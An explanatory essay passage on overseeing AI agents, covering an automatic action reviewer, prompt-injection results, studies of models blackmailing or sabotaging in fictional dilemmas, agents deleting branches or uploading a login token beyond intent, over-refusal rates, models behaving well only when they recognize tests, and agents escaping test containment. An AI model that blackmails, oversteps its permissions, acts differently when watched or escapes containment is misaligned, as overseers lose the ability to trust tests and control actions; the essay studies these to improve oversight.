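In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, an automatic reviewer, the default on its individual and team plans. It allows actions that look safe and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. Auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let arbitrary programs run.

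gu-log (2026), a website that summarized Anthropic's technical account, describes how users can adjust the reviewer. At first it trusts only the code repository in which the agent is working, and users can add other places, such as a company's storage. Like SafeOpt, this starts from a small trusted region. But the user enlarges the region by declaration, and no trial has to confirm that a newly trusted place is safe.

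To compare auto mode's reviewer with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each tester's session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode let through, so using both would have raised the rate only to 89.6%.

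The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. But that cannot easily explain why rejections fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, since the stakes stayed the same. When an overseer must approve every action, the permitted set can therefore grow because the overseer is tired.

Even with a good reviewer, some models are safer to trust than others. Anthropic commissioned a test in which outsiders hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 19.03% of attempts when it had full access to the computer, and in 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09% with no reviewer, and none of the attacks succeeded against them in auto mode. A permission that was reasonable for one model may therefore be dangerous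 for another, and keeping the same list of permissions after changing models means relying on evidence about the old model.

### Whether safety carries over to new permissions

Anthropic also keeps a log of incidents in which its agents did more than their users intended. One agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Programmers often delete branches, and the command is harmless when someone wants them gone. An overseer therefore needs to know both what an action does and when the agent will use it before granting permission.

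Pretraining helps a language model a great deal in judging what an action does. The model learns to predict huge amounts of text, which can include manuals, accident reports and programmers' complaints. A reviewing model can therefore recognize that a command erases a disk without anyone running it. In one case at Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent from shutting down processes on about 2,000 units of a computing system, and nobody had to see the damage first. What a model learns from text is the kind of outside evidence that the proofs exclude, like an operator's report on the pump's high setting. It also links actions that lie on no common scale, which certified widening had difficulty doing. Lock-in is much less likely when an overseer can read about an action instead of trying it.

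The overseer has to infer how a new model will use a new permission from the model's behavior elsewhere, because no manual describes it. The inference therefore depends on how well the model's training generalizes.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each copy took the unethical option:

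| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI declines and discusses its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

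Training the model on thousands of good decisions in nearly identical situations had little effect, while training it on the reasons worked much better. The advice conversations resembled the test least, because the person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet training on them achieved the same result with about 1/28 of the text, and the resulting model did best overall in a broader automated audit.

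Training on close copies of the test can also make the test misleading. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training lowered the rate of misbehavior in the test without improving results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A low score after such training is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere, because the training mainly changes behavior in the test. In SafeOpt's terms, the tested action has become less correlated with the others, and no one can detect that from test results alone.

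Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a story about another AI. Pretraining gives a reviewer the broad knowledge that helps it judge commands, but it also includes science fiction in which AI systems turn against people. In one experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories of AI systems that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

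Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that a model's training examples may reveal little about its behavior elsewhere. They had models read documents about intended behavior before the usual training on examples. Two models that read different documents and then received identical examples could adopt different values. An overseer who compared them only on cases like those examples might see no difference. Similarly, the two models of the autopilot agreed perfectly at k = 0.5 but disagreed at k = 0.25.

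Researchers have also found that alignment training can transfer well to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

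Both can be right. Chen and colleagues tested whether a remedy for deception also works on other tests of deception. An overseer may want to know whether good behavior when editing files predicts good behavior when making payments, and those two tasks differ more than two tests of deception do.

Researchers could test directly whether a model's behavior with one permission predicts its behavior with another. They could take 30 versions of a model with different training and record how often each misuses its permissions when editing files. They would then repeat the test with payments, in a setting where errors can be undone. If the versions that do well with files also do well with payments, including versions given extra safety training on files alone, then a model's record with files is evidence about how it will handle payments. If the extra training improves only the results for files,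 the overseer has to test payments separately.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means that a model or its reviewer refuses requests that would have done no harm. An overseer can always reduce it by refusing less, but this also lets more harm through. It is harder to reduce over-refusal without allowing more harm.

Auto mode's early results show the conflict. Its first stage flags suspicious actions, and its second examines them further. gu-log reports that on 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and both stages together 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the wrong blocks but more than doubled the misses. With only 52 cases, the full process's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even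 at a wrong-block rate of 0.4% per call, an agent that makes 100 harmless calls in a session has a 33% chance of at least one wrong block, if errors are independent.

Better information can ease the conflict. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The reviewer then missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. Sending code to a private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may be a leak, so a reviewer with this information can allow the first and block the second. In the bee experiments, learners who noticed the second feature could make a similar distinction.

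Anthropic does not report whether wrong blocks increased after this change. It says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode works without slowing legitimate tasks. But that figure does not show how many of the blocks were justified.

Training the model itself raises the same question. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often models made harmful choices, but not how often they refused harmless requests, so the low rates of harmful choices could in principle come with more refusals. Chen and colleagues' methods largely preserved the models' general capability, but a model can remain good at mathematics and still refuse harmless questions about medicines.

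To find out whether training reduces over-refusal without raising harm, researchers need to measure how often the same model refuses harmless requests and complies with similar-looking harmful ones, before and after the training. With agents, an overseer can also run a random sample of blocked actions on a copy of the user's files. The results would show which of those blocks were mistaken, much as the lender's random loans showed which applicants would have repaid.

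### Whether an overseer can believe a trial

Results from a copy are useful only if the model behaves there as it would on the original. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses a set of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior, because it recognized them as tests. When Lindsey's team partly suppressed that recognition by steering (altering a model's internal activity while it runs), the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

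The 8% is not a reliable estimate of misbehavior in real use, because steering may cause some misbehavior and partial suppression may leave some hidden. Still, the original 0% was clearly poor evidence of how the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

A simple model shows how much evidence recognition can destroy. Suppose a model recognizes a share r of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, while it misbehaves at a rate q in the others, as it would in real use. Testers then observe a rate of (1 − r)q. If they see no misbehavior in n tests, the 95% upper bound on q is about 3/((1 − r)n). For 1,000 clean tests, that gives:

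| Share of tests the model recognizes | Upper bound on misbehavior in real use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 100% | none |

The test in the last row is like the pump's medium setting because a safe model and a dangerous one produce the same readings. This is lock-in, even though the overseer hasn't forbidden any tests.

Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model treats a contrived dilemma as fiction, it may act out a dramatic ending it would not choose in ordinary work. The overseer might then withhold a permission that the model would have used safely.

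The bound is useful only if the overseer knows r. The overseer can estimate r by looking for remarks about tests in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey is concerned that this method is becoming less reliable because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

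Records of real use largely avoid this problem because there is no test for the model to recognize. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode and may have differed in other ways, and because flagged sessions are not typical. Overseers also get such data only after the harm has happened, which is why licences that expand in stages begin where mistakes matter least.

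### When the test is itself a risk

Test environments have failed to contain agents, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) document in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Axios reports in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

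An overseer therefore cannot assume that a contained test is safe for everything outside it. The licensed trial in the earlier calculation was worth 8,950. A 1% chance that the agent escapes and does damage of 100,000 would reduce that by 1,000, so the trial would still be worth running. If the damage could reach 1,000,000, the same chance would reduce the trial's value by 10,000, and it would no longer be worth running.

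Making a test safer can also make it less believable. An environment with invented companies and no live network protects real systems, but a capable model may easily recognize it as a test. Connecting the environment to real systems makes it more convincing but puts them at risk. An overseer can partly avoid this tradeoff by building tests from copies of real work, with real files and ordinary requests but no connection to the systems the work came from.

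Researchers could also use such copies to check directly whether trials predict real use. With users' consent, they could rebuild situations from real sessions as tests and compare how often the same model misbehaves in the originals and in the copies. They would also need to vary how easily the model can recognize the copies as tests. If misbehavior stays constant as recognition falls, the overseer has good reason to rely on trials. If misbehavior rises, the overseer can estimate the rate with no recognition, but only by extrapolating beyond the observed cases. The comparison needs a lot of data when the harm is rare. For example, if the model misbehaves in 0.2% of real cases but only 0.1% of copies, researchers would need about 23,500 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
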